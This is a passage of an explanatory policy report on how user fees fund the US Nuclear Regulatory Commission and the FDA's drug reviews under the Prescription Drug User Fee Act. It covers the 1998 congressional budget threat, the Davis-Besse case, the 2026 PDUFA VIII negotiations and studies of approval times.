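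The NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, objected publicly the day before the full committee was due to consider the plan. In the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), she said that more than 500 of the lost jobs would be in nuclear plant oversight, nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety. The subcommittee had compared the NRC's resources with those of France and Japan. Jackson replied that France had one national utility running three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities running about 80 designs. She also said that several of the subcommittee's criticisms were "longstanding nuclear power industry issues."

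The full committee reversed the cut but kept the criticisms. Congress eventually gave the NRC about $470 million, some $20 million below its request, a much smaller loss that still affected the staff. Jackson told Domenici in July that the Senate's version would mean about 170 fewer posts by the end of fiscal 2000, less reactor inspection, and no more studies of operating experience with nuclear materials. She also wrote that the NRC would prepare its next budget around a revised approach to regulation, with the two appropriations bills "as a catalyst."

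The main result was the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000. Until then, NRC managers had periodically reviewed and graded plants and put the worst performers on a "watch list." The new process relied on numerical performance indicators and on inspection findings ranked by risk. The House and Senate appropriations committees had urged the overhaul, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), had presented its own design for an oversight process in July 1998. That design appears in *Near Death*, a slide lecture on the episode by NRC historian Tom Wellock.

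The episode looks a lot like capture, because the nuclear industry complained, a senator friendly to it threatened the regulator's budget, and the regulator adopted a system of the general kind the industry wanted. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires a shift away from the public interest, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The consulting firm Towers Perrin had criticized the old system's gradings as subjective in 1994, and the NRC agreed with much of the criticism. In 1996 the NRC had commissioned Arthur Andersen to study its senior managers' meetings, and it was already combining its assessments into one process, due for completion late in 1998. The threat sped up this reform and probably moved it closer to what NEI wanted.

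At a Senate hearing on July 30, 1998 (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999), witnesses disagreed about whether the NRC was too strict or too lax. NEI's president, Joe Colvin, complained of requirements that did not directly relate to public health and safety, and asked Congress to authorize the NRC's budget one year at a time until it was satisfied with the changes. James Rhodes, of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, presented NRC data in which significant events at plants fell by a factor of 20 between 1985 and 1997. If those data were right, fewer inspections could have been a sensible response to safer plants.

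Gary Jones of GAO described the opposite problem. At three plants with serious trouble, GAO had found that the NRC knew about the defects and acted late. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the NRC listed 43 deficiencies for the owner to fix before restarting, and had cited all but five of them before the shutdown. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group critical of nuclear safety practices, said nine plants were then shut down for many months because their owners had lost track of how their emergency equipment was supposed to work. He thought the examples of overregulation and underregulation were probably both valid, because the NRC regulated "subjectively and inconsistently."

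A more objective process could answer all of these complaints, but cutting inspectors answered only those of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). In February 2000 the NRC decided to remove about three dozen on-site inspectors, roughly 20 percent of the total, and the advocacy group Public Citizen protested in *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000). A PaineWebber research note quoted in the institute's *NEI Insight* (1999) had been more positive, describing nuclear regulation as "changing rapidly and for the better."

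The cut would have mainly benefited licensees. In fiscal 1998 fees covered $454.4 million of the NRC's $472.8 million budget, so a $90 million cut would have saved taxpayers almost nothing and licensees nearly the whole amount, up to about $865,000 a year for each of the 104 reactors. If taxes had funded the agency, a senator could at least have defended the cut as a saving for taxpayers.

Even so, lower fees do not seem to have been the industry's main goal. Colvin told the senators that the most significant business uncertainty for nuclear companies was the regulatory process. A plant that stays shut for a month because of a dispute with inspectors loses far more than $865,000. And the threat relied on Congress's control of the appropriation, which Congress would have had even if taxpayers had funded the agency.

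Congress also had power over the fee law itself. The NRC's duty to recover about 100 percent of its budget through fees was due to drop to 33 percent at the end of September 1998. The NRC supported a bill to extend its fee authority through 2003, but Congress extended it for one year, and in 1999 for one more, as the Congressional Record shows. Legislators had a strong reason to renew it, since a lapse would have shifted nearly $300 million to taxpayers. Still, for two years the NRC could not be sure who would fund it a year later.

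### Davis-Besse

The best-documented case of the NRC weighing a company's finances against safety came soon afterward. In August 2001 the NRC asked owners of plants with a high risk of cracked nozzles in the reactor vessel lid to inspect the nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a planned shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant and sent it to the Commission on November 21. Eight days later the director of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

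On March 5 maintenance workers found a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel's lid, where acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel. In a later fact sheet, the NRC said the hole did not cause an accident but called it the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine the agency had ever imposed.

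The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy had largely driven the delay. He traced this to one of the agency's official performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, which he said staff had followed at the expense of the safety purpose behind the December deadline.

Chairman Richard Meserve (2003), replying for a unanimous Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called the finding incorrect and the whole report unfair. He argued that the relevant experts had all agreed the cracks posed no significant safety concern for a few more weeks, and that inspections later found cracks of the size and type they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when it allowed the delay. Meserve conceded only that the staff should have written down their reasons earlier and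 better understood the company's temporary safety measures.

Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, because the staff were deciding about cracks and the hole came from corrosion. But GAO's independent review of the decision, *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), was harsher than he was. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, so the agency borrowed guidance for license changes and did not always follow it. The NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet it still exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted. These findings undermine the defense that safety came first and cost was considered only afterward.

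Fees seem to have played no part. Neither Bell's five findings nor Meserve's reply mentions them, and the finances at issue were FirstEnergy's. The NRC's income did not depend on whether Davis-Besse was running, because a plant keeps its license and owes its annual fee during a temporary shutdown, and the total the agency collects is fixed anyway.

The pressure on the NRC in 1998 is a more plausible influence. By February 1999 the agency was listing reduced "unnecessary NRC and licensee burden" from minor enforcement among its achievements. Sparing companies pointless costs is a reasonable goal for a regulator, but having recently come close to losing a fifth of its budget over complaints about burden, the NRC may have given this goal too much weight. The Inspector General's findings are consistent with that but don't prove it, because he did not examine how the goal came about.

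In testimony from about 2001, UCS drew on decades of such cases to urge the country not to consider expanding nuclear power until it had, for the first time, "a consistently effective regulator." By that account, the regulator's weakness began before full fee recovery.

### Fewer reactors, larger bills

As reactors close, each remaining reactor owes more in fees. Owners shut five reactors in 2013 and 2014, which left 99. If the NRC's costs had stayed the same, each of those 99 would have owed about 5 percent more.

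In 2014 the NRC began Project Aim, an internal program to match its staff and spending to a smaller workload than it had planned for. It dropped or reduced lower-priority work and let its staff shrink. The program was partly a response to reactor closures, but the shortfall in expected applications mattered more, because annual fees rise when billable work falls. If an applicant withdraws, the engineers who were reviewing its design stay on the payroll, and existing licensees pay for their time.

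At 2026 rates, a reviewer who bills 1,481 hours a year brings in about $499,000. If 100 such reviewers ran out of billable work and the NRC kept them all, about $50 million would move to annual fees, or about $525,000 per reactor if reactors bore the whole amount. The closure of eight other reactors would raise each reactor's fee by about the same amount. So owners of existing plants had good reason to want the NRC to shed staff it had hired for someone else's projects. A tax-funded agency would probably have faced pressure to shrink too, but taxpayers would have noticed the cost less than the owners of 99 reactors did.

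Smaller budgets eventually affected inspections. In July 2019 NRC staff proposed fewer and narrower inspections, partly to reduce costs. NEI welcomed "smarter regulations" that would let operators concentrate on what most affects safety, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator seeks to improve efficiency*. A Senate bill that year would have cut $66.5 million from the NRC's budget request.

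A spiral of closures like the one in the Gas Storage Office example seems unlikely for large reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the 2026 annual fee of $5.9 million adds about 75 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. That is roughly 2 percent of revenue if power sells for $35 per megawatt-hour. The fee is noticeable, but whether a plant survives depends on other costs. Fees matter more to small licensees, such as the industrial radiographers who owed $2,600 more after Connecticut left.

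### The cost of asking early

Companies with new designs complain instead that they must pay by the hour to talk to the NRC, sometimes years before they have a product to sell. Suppose a start-up wants to know whether its unusual cooling system would need extra testing, and answering takes the staff 200 hours. At the full 2026 rate, the advice would cost $67,400. A utility could easily pay that, but a start-up might put off the question until it has finished the design, when a bad answer would cost everyone far more.

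The charge also has a justification. If advice were free, applicants would have little reason to prepare before asking, and existing licensees or taxpayers would pay for the wasted time. As a compromise, Congress set a reduced rate in the ADVANCE Act that also covers some early contact. At that rate, the same 200 hours cost $30,800. The NRC said its 2026 fees would reduce "financial hurdles for companies exploring entry into the nuclear sector," according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026).

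It is difficult to measure how many companies the hourly rate has deterred, because a firm that never contacts the NRC leaves no record. Firms that do apply also face costs much larger than the NRC's invoices. At the 1998 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, subcommittee chairman James Inhofe described a company that spent seven years and $30 million trying to license a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana before it gave up. He didn't say how much of the money went to the NRC and how much to the company's own engineers and lawyers, and he complained mainly about the seven years. The hourly bill makes delay more expensive, but a seven-year review would hurt a company with investors waiting even if the NRC charged nothing.

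Hourly billing affects the NRC's own behavior less than critics sometimes suppose. Because its total income is fixed, longer reviews don't increase that income, but without a deadline or a cap, they don't reduce it either.

### The pressure of 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300, whose fee caps the NRC has already adopted, also called for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within a year. It directed the NRC to reorganize in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and to cut staff, though teams that license new reactors could grow.

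Other measures affected the commissioners and their rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reported that the public sees even routine draft rules only after the White House and the NRC agree on them, which has slowed the agency in some cases. In June 2025 Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Joe Biden. Hanson said Trump gave no cause. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned the following month, citing her family.

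The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group that opposes the changes, reported in *Rubber Stamp?* (2025) that Adam Blake, a DOGE staff member, told NRC staff to "rubber stamp" reactor projects that the Departments of Energy and Defense had approved. Some companies regulated by the NRC have been content with the agency. The chief executive of General Matter, a nuclear fuel start-up with ties to the Trump ally Peter Thiel, told E&E News that the NRC had been "constructive and engaged."

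Almost none of this pressure came through the fees. Trump used his powers over appointments, federal employment and regulatory review, which he would also have had over a tax-funded commission. The caps on service fees are the exception, and they add to the pressure from the deadlines.

Congress had also been asking for speed, and in the ADVANCE Act it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* in May 2026, one senator praised the NRC for scaling back its main reactor oversight and inspection programs, which would save staff and money.

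Fee funding did little to protect the NRC's staff from cuts. Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025) gives a budget of $944.1 million for fiscal 2025, the same as the year before. That year the government offered NRC employees money to leave, and enough of them accepted to push up the hourly rate for the remaining work. Congress still raised the budget for 2026. Saving taxpayers money is a weak reason for such cuts because the agency recovers most of its costs from industry, and in the short run the companies paying those fees didn't save either.

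## What do drug companies pay for under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act?

Drug companies pay for one FDA program, the review of prescription drugs, whereas the NRC's licensees pay for most of that agency's budget. Congress sets the terms of the NRC's fees, but drug companies' trade associations negotiate theirs with the FDA every five years. In return for the fees, the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline. A company owes its fees whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

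### The bargain of 1992

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company must submit an application containing its trial results and manufacturing plans, and the FDA must find the drug safe and effective. By the late 1980s the FDA had fallen badly behind on reviews. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a history by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association, reports that the law gave the FDA 180 days for most applications, and that by 1992 it was taking more than three times as long. Over 70 percent of new medicines went on sale abroad first, a delay that became known as the "drug lag."

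The FDA had too few reviewers. Andrew Kish, who works on the fee program at the FDA's drug center, recalled that "we just didn't have the staff to do the work" (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*). *Primer*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, adds that one-year budgets made it hard to hire and train specialists, so review times varied widely between the FDA's divisions.

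AIDS activists made the delays a public scandal. In October 1988 the group ACT UP demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to treatments. Some of the activists' demands, such as access to drugs still in trials, did not depend on how many reviewers the FDA employed, but they made it hard for politicians to defend slow reviews as caution.

According to BIO, the drug industry agreed to pay on the condition that the fees were reasonable, all the money went to improving reviews, and the FDA committed to specific review targets. Congress passed the Act in October 1992, expecting it to raise $327 million over five years.

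How long reviews took before the Act affects how one judges it, and lobbyists tend to quote the largest figure. BIO gives a median review time of 29 months for the late 1980s. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives 29 months as the average for 1992. But the FDA promised to cut approval times from 20 months to 12, so 20 months is the better starting point.

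### The application fee and the program fee

Under the 1992 Act, companies paid three fees, on applications, factories and products. Congress reduced these to two in 2017. A company now pays an application fee when it submits a drug for approval and an annual program fee for each approved product. Like the NRC's annual fee, the program fee covers work that the regulator does not bill to any one company.

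| Fiscal year | Application with clinical data | Application without clinical data | Program fee per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4,310,002 | $2,155,001 | $403,889 |
| 2026 | $4,682,003 | $2,341,002 | $442,213 |
| 2027 | $4,600,753 | $2,300,376 | $416,857 |

The rates come from *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates* and *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, both by RAPS, a professional society for people who handle drug regulation. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

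Each strength of a drug can count as a separate product, but the FDA charges at most five program fees per approved application, according to Lachman Consultants' *Get Ready for PDUFA Program Fee Invoices for 2027* (2026). The maker of a drug sold in seven strengths would therefore owe five fees, or $2,084,285, for fiscal 2027. Companies generally owe no program fee for products that face generic competition.

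The application fee has exceptions too. Small companies can get a waiver for their first application, and drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) are exempt. The FDA can also waive fees to protect public health or where they would be a barrier to innovation.

### How the FDA arrives at the yearly total

Like the NRC, the FDA sets its fees to meet a revenue target, but the target comes from a formula rather than from the agency's whole budget. Each time Congress renews the Act, it writes in a base amount that the FDA and industry have negotiated. Every year the FDA adjusts the base for inflation and expected workload, adds certain hiring and other direct costs, and raises or lowers the total to keep its cash reserve within set limits. The base for fiscal 2027 is $1,515 million, almost 6 percent more than the year before. Congress must also authorize the collection of the fees each year in an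 appropriations act.

Application fees must supply 20 percent of the revenue target and program fees the other 80 percent. If the target equaled the fiscal 2027 base, the FDA would need $303 million from application fees, equivalent to about 66 full fees, and $1,212 million from program fees on roughly 2,900 products.

Company fees fell in fiscal 2027 even though the base rose, which can happen if more payers share the total or the adjustments shrink. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) called the decrease unusual and suggested it might be due to either the FDA's recent staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications that require a fee.

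### The trigger

When drug companies pay for reviews, Congress might be tempted to spend its own money elsewhere. The companies would then be paying for reviewers that taxpayers used to fund, and reviews would be no faster. To prevent this, the law allows the FDA to collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own appropriation for the agency above a set level, based on the fiscal 1997 appropriation and adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also keep spending a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug reviews before it can spend the fees.

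Suppose the minimum is $300 million, Congress provides $310 million, and the fees bring in $1.2 billion. Congress can cut $10 million without affecting the fees. If it cuts $11 million, the FDA also loses the $1.2 billion, so nobody trying to save money would propose it. The rule benefits both the companies and the FDA, though a careless budget could do serious damage.

The trigger protects a minimum level of taxpayer funding but does not require that funding to grow with the program. Kish said fees paid for 7 percent of the program in 1993 and 78 percent in 2024, when it cost $1.7 billion. Taxpayers paid the remaining $370 million or so. In 1992 they had paid for the whole program, which cost $135 million, or about $300 million in 2024 prices. Companies have therefore paid for nearly all the program's growth since the Act.

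### One application, from payment to decision

A company that submits an application with clinical trial data on January 4, 2027, for a heart drug with a new active ingredient would pay $4,600,753 at submission.

The FDA has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. If it refuses the file, it refunds 75 percent of the fee, about $3.45 million. If it accepts, the review period starts on March 5. The goal date for a standard application is ten months later, January 5, 2028. For a priority review, which is for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, the goal date is six months later, September 5, 2027.

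Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and manufacturing specialists then examine the data, ask the company for more, and may inspect its factories. They meet the company late in the review to discuss unresolved problems. If the company submits a major new analysis, the FDA can extend the goal date by three months.

By the goal date, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the problems that prevent approval. If it refuses approval, it keeps the fee, but the company can fix the problems and resubmit without paying again. The FDA aims to meet the goal date for 90 percent of applications. If it misses one, the drug isn't approved automatically and the company gets no refund. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes," in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring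 US trials top of mind*.

Companies accept these terms because delay costs them much more than the fee. If the heart drug would sell $500 million a year, a month's delay would cost about $42 million in sales, nine times the application fee.

If the FDA approves the drug in three strengths, the company owes about $1.25 million a year in program fees. Over ten years, those fees would total nearly three times the application fee. The FDA would collect no extra revenue, because it divides the same revenue target among more products, so each of the other 2,900 products would owe about $430 less.

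The FDA's income depends more on the number of applications than on the number of approvals. The FDA sets the application fee using a ten-year average of paying applications, so if 56 arrive instead of 66, it collects $46 million less than planned. It could make up the difference from its reserve or a later year's fees. The FDA therefore has a small financial reason to encourage companies to apply, but no financial reason to approve their applications.

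### What the fees may pay for

Congress limited the 1992 fees to reviewing applications, so monitoring drugs after approval depended on taxpayers' money. This monitoring is needed because a large trial may involve a few thousand patients, while rare side effects often appear only when millions of people take a drug.

The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend fees on collecting and reviewing safety information for up to three years after a drug's approval, but only for drugs approved after October 1, 2002. The FDA could not spend these fees on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks, because it had approved the drug in 1999.

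In 2007 Congress let the FDA spend fees on a drug's safety for as long as the drug is on the market. The FDA could now use the money to improve systems for reporting side effects, enforce the studies it requires after approval, and run special safety programs for riskier drugs. The plan set aside $225 million for safety after approval, about 11 percent of the expected fees. Some of the new money went to Sentinel, an electronic system that monitors the safety of products already in use.

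BIO's figures show how quickly the fees grew as the list of uses got longer. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the early ones are planned five-year totals divided by five.

| Version of the Act | Fiscal years | Fees per year ($ million) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDUFA I | 1993–1997 | 65 | Fees for review work |
| PDUFA II | 1998–2002 | 120 | Higher fees |
| PDUFA III | 2003–2007 | 250 | Safety monitoring for up to three years after approval |
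| PDUFA IV | 2008–2012 | 390 | Safety monitoring throughout a drug's life |
| PDUFA V | 2013–2017 | 693 (base, 2013) | More meetings with companies during reviews of new drugs |
| PDUFA VI | 2018–2022 | 879 (base) | Two fees in place of three |
| PDUFA VII | 2023–2027 | 1,434 (base, 2026) | More staff for cell and gene therapies |

The fees still can't pay for just anything the FDA does. Generic drugs and medical devices, for example, have fee programs of their own.

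### The commitment letter and the five-year limit

Congress sets the fees and spending limits in the statute, but the FDA's promises are in the commitment letter. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, includes goal dates, deadlines for answering companies' requests for meetings, and promises on hiring, computer systems and guidance documents.

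American Action Forum's *Primer* describes the legal procedure for renewing the Act. Before negotiating with industry, the FDA must announce its plans, hold a public meeting and take written comments for 30 days. During the negotiations, it must consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly and publish minutes of its meetings with industry within 30 days. Afterward, it must publish its draft recommendations, take comments for another 30 days, hold a second public meeting, and send a final version to Congress by January 15 of the year the law expires.

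The FDA loses its authority to collect the fees if Congress does not renew the law in time. According to BIO, the agency has prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as past deadlines approached. *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Congress therefore treats renewal as a must-pass bill, which makes it a convenient place to attach other changes to drug law. The NRC's annual fees have had no expiry date since 2005, so reactor owners have no comparable occasion to bargain.

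### Renewing the Act for fiscal 2028 to 2032

The current law, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA opened the renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025, where then-commissioner Marty Makary said he would like lower fees. Negotiations with industry began on November 4, 2025, and ended in May 2026. The industry's negotiators came from BIO, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies, and a trade association for over-the-counter medicines.

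These negotiators said the commitment letter took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. There were seven consultation meetings with patient and consumer groups. The last, on May 20, 2026, lasted 30 minutes, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). At that meeting, the FDA confirmed that its negotiations with industry had ended, went over the timetable, and took requests.

FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's web page on the renewal, listed 57 sessions with industry by January 8, 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups by January 9. These totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because industry and the FDA split the work among groups covering finance, manufacturing, safety after approval and other topics, and five of those groups met on the opening day alone. But the 12 sessions on finance alone still outnumbered the three with patient and consumer groups.

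In their meetings with the FDA, companies exchanged drafts and counterproposals, while patient and consumer groups gave their views, which FDA staff summarized for the negotiators. On April 20, 2026, the FDA gave the groups a two-hour overview of the nearly complete proposed agreement. According to the FDA (2026) minutes, some participants worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. They also objected that the agreement had no measures of whether the fees were producing faster, safer drugs for patients. Others welcomed the workshops on rare diseases and the attention to manufacturing quality.

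The FDA released the proposed letter on August 13, 2026. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that its review goals for new drugs are unchanged. Several additions address industry complaints about potentially avoidable refusals. For example, companies could meet with the FDA about their factories before applying and again after an inspection. The FDA could also extend the goal date once, by three months, to settle problems found in an inspection. An outside assessor would study how the FDA handles first reviews of new drugs, a subject industry had raised in its own proposal.

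The agreement would change the program's funding more than its deadlines. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a net reduction of $48.3 million in the base, or about 3 percent of the fiscal 2027 base, mostly from administrative savings. The agreement would also end a separate adjustment for hiring and retaining staff and lower the maximum reserve. But it would set money aside to restore the program's staff to the fiscal 2025 level, so the FDA would be promising to rebuild its workforce with a slightly smaller base.

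### From a $10 million charge to a $2 million discount

The Trump administration also wanted to use the fees to bring drug trials back to the United States. In a 2025 speech, Makary suggested that companies running phase 1 trials abroad should perhaps "pay a higher user fee," according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. A phase 1 trial is usually the first test of a drug in people.

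On November 6, 2025, the FDA turned the idea into a proposal. According to the FDA (2025) minutes, companies that ran phase 1 trials in the United States would pay a reduced application fee. Other companies would pay higher fees every year, starting when they asked the FDA for permission to begin human trials.

According to the FDA (2025), industry negotiators responded a week later that they shared the goal, but that companies began trials abroad because of time, cost and complexity, and that 90 percent of drugs fail before a company applies for approval. At that failure rate, a $10 million surcharge on applications would cost a company an average of $1 million for each drug that entered trials. A yearly fee from the start of trials would apply to every drug in trials, including those of small companies with nothing to sell.

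By early 2026 the FDA had dropped the yearly charge, according to its minutes, but it still wanted a large gap between the application fees. On February 26, industry called the proposed threefold difference "excessively punitive," in the minutes' words, and suggested that companies with domestic trials pay half the normal fee and all others pay the full amount (FDA 2026). The FDA agreed on March 5 (FDA 2026).

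BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that a $2 million discount would replace a $10 million penalty. If one fee is three times the other, a $10 million gap implies fees of roughly $5 million and $15 million, which is consistent with the minutes, though they give only the ratio. Half of the fiscal 2027 fee is $2.3 million, close to the reported discount.

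Companies got the structure they wanted, but the FDA refused to negotiate over their other request, which was for faster review of applications to begin human trials. Industry considered this a better way to attract trials. The FDA also kept its proposal to limit the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States. It won a new charge on orphan drugs, at the half rate industry had suggested, when a company first applies to sell one for a common disease.

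The discount will probably do little to bring trials back to the United States. It applies only to drugs whose phase 1 trials begin after October 1, 2027, and companies usually need years to get from phase 1 to an application, so few could claim it before the new law expired in 2032. BioSpace's *For PDUFA VIII, the most valuable incentive may be time*, an opinion piece, objects that the discount arrives years after a company has decided where to run its first trial. If one drug in ten reaches an application, a $2.3 million saving is worth about $230,000 on average when the company makes that decision.

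It would also bring back a small version of the penalty, because application fees must still raise a fifth of the total and other applicants would have to make up for the discount. If a third of the 66 applications in the earlier example paid half, the FDA would need a full fee of about $5.5 million to raise the same $303 million. Companies with foreign trials would then pay about $900,000 more than they do now, and companies with domestic trials would save about $1.8 million. Because the FDA uses a ten-year average to set the fee, the increase would be gradual, and the agency would collect less than planned in the meantime.

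Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that these fee changes are in the FDA's notice of August 14, 2026, not in the letter, because they need legislation. Congress could therefore still change them. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) urged legislators to ask whether the discount would change companies' behavior, but doubted that public comments would reopen the agreement.

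The FDA presented the proposals at a public meeting on September 16, 2026. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026) lists officials from BIO and PhRMA on the agenda alongside FDA staff. Written comments were due October 16. On October 14, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in support of the agreement and asked Congress to renew the law well before it expires. The FDA has until January 15, 2027, to consider the comments and send Congress its final recommendations, which leaves Congress about eight and a half months to pass the bill.

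## Did user fees give the FDA more capacity?

The FDA's drug review staff nearly doubled in the first eight years of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, from 1,277 full-time posts in fiscal 1992 to 2,346 in fiscal 2000. These counts come from GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), which a Senate committee requested before the Act's second renewal. Taxpayers supplied the whole $120 million that the FDA spent on drug reviews in fiscal 1992. In fiscal 2001 they supplied $163 million, and companies supplied $161 million. (The figure of $135 million for the program before fees is closer to the total for fiscal 1993, when the first fees arrived.)

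Approvals also got faster. The median time from application to approval, including any months the company spent answering questions, fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to 6 for priority drugs. But approvals were already speeding up before the Act, and the fees were introduced together with deadlines, so the fees were not responsible for the whole drop.

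### Approval times before the Act

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 FDA-approved drugs that companies had submitted from fiscal 1980 onward. One of the researchers, the economist Tomas Philipson, was on leave from his university at the time to advise the FDA's commissioner.

| Period | Mean approval time (months) | Median (months) |
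|---|---|---|
| 1979–1986 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–1992 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| PDUFA I (1992–1997) | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| PDUFA II (1997–2002) | 16.1 | 12.3 |

The mean approval time had fallen by more than five months before companies paid any fees. To separate the Act's effect from this trend, the researchers fitted a regression with one yearly rate of change for the whole period and an additional rate under each version of the Act. They adjusted for factors including disease type, priority status and whether the applicant was American. They estimated that approval times were falling by 1.7 percent a year without the Act, and by a further 7.6 percent a year under PDUFA I.

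On these estimates, the average approval time would have gone from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002 without the Act. With the Act it went to 14.2, so the Act accounts for 6.2 months of the 10-month fall. (The paper's abstract calls the fall without the Act 6 percent, but 24.2 to 20.4 is 16 percent.)

The split between the Act and the old trend is uncertain because the estimate of the trend is imprecise. Its 95 percent range runs from almost no decline in approval times to a decline of about 3.3 percent a year. Without the Act, approvals in 2002 would have taken about 24 months at the slow end of that range and about 17 at the fast end, so the Act would account for anywhere from nearly all of the drop to roughly a third of it. When the researchers added measures of how long the FDA had lacked a confirmed commissioner, the estimated trend changed considerably and in one version reversed,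 though they considered those results fragile.

The Act's advantage over the old trend also shrank. In 1997 approvals took 14.9 months on average, 7.4 fewer than they would have under the old trend. By 2002 the gap was down to 6.2 months. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the FDA made the easy improvements first.

Approvals came well after the FDA's goal dates, because the FDA can meet a goal date without approving the drug. It could send an "approvable" letter listing what remained to fix, which met the goal and started another round of review. Under PDUFA I, the goal was to review 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, but only 14 percent of the standard drugs in the study had been approved by then. Of the standard applications that the FDA approved in fiscal 1998, 54 percent were approved in the first round, compared with 37 percent in 2001. GAO found that both the FDA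 and industry acknowledged that the goals were producing extra rounds.

This problem has since eased. The FDA approved 68 percent of standard applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*. The denominator includes applications the FDA never approves, which GAO excluded, so the improvement since 2001 is probably larger than it appears.

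### More reviewers or firmer deadlines

Either the money or the deadlines could have sped up reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. They concluded that the amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source.

Their method, a duration model, estimates how likely the FDA is to approve a pending application as time passes, so they could include the 320 applications without an approval, which a study of approved drugs has to leave out. In *Commands and Estimates*, a technical note on the study, Carpenter reported several versions of the model that adjusted for the company, the disease and a steady trend over time. Some versions give about 2.4 months per 100 staff and others about 6. He also cautioned that the analysis was "observational, not experimental,"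 so the estimated effect of staff could include the effects of other changes at the time.

The FDA's drug center grew from 1,408 staff in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. At the estimated 3.3 months saved per 100 additional staff, the extra 372 people would have cut reviews by about 12 months. That is nearly the whole fall in GAO's median for standard drugs, but about twice the reduction that Berndt and colleagues credit to the Act. Either the staffing estimate is too high, or something else, such as the new work the FDA took on in 1997, was slowing reviews.

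Olson (2002), a health policy researcher then at Yale, used yearly averages for 1971 to 1998 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After adjusting for the FDA's budget or staff and for the number of applications, she found that the reform itself had cut review times by 34 to 35 percent. Before 1992, years with more staff tended to have slower reviews, and several budget increases had achieved little. She credits the faster reviews to the requirement that Congress renew the fees every five years, because managers at the drug center knew that Congress might let the fees lapse if they missed their goals.

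Her evidence on staffing before 1992 is weaker than it sounds, because a government tends to hire reviewers when a backlog builds up. Extra staff would then coincide with slow reviews even if each new reviewer sped them up. Carpenter and colleagues can't easily separate the effect of new staff from that of the goal dates, since both arrived together after 1992 and controlling for a steady time trend doesn't distinguish them.

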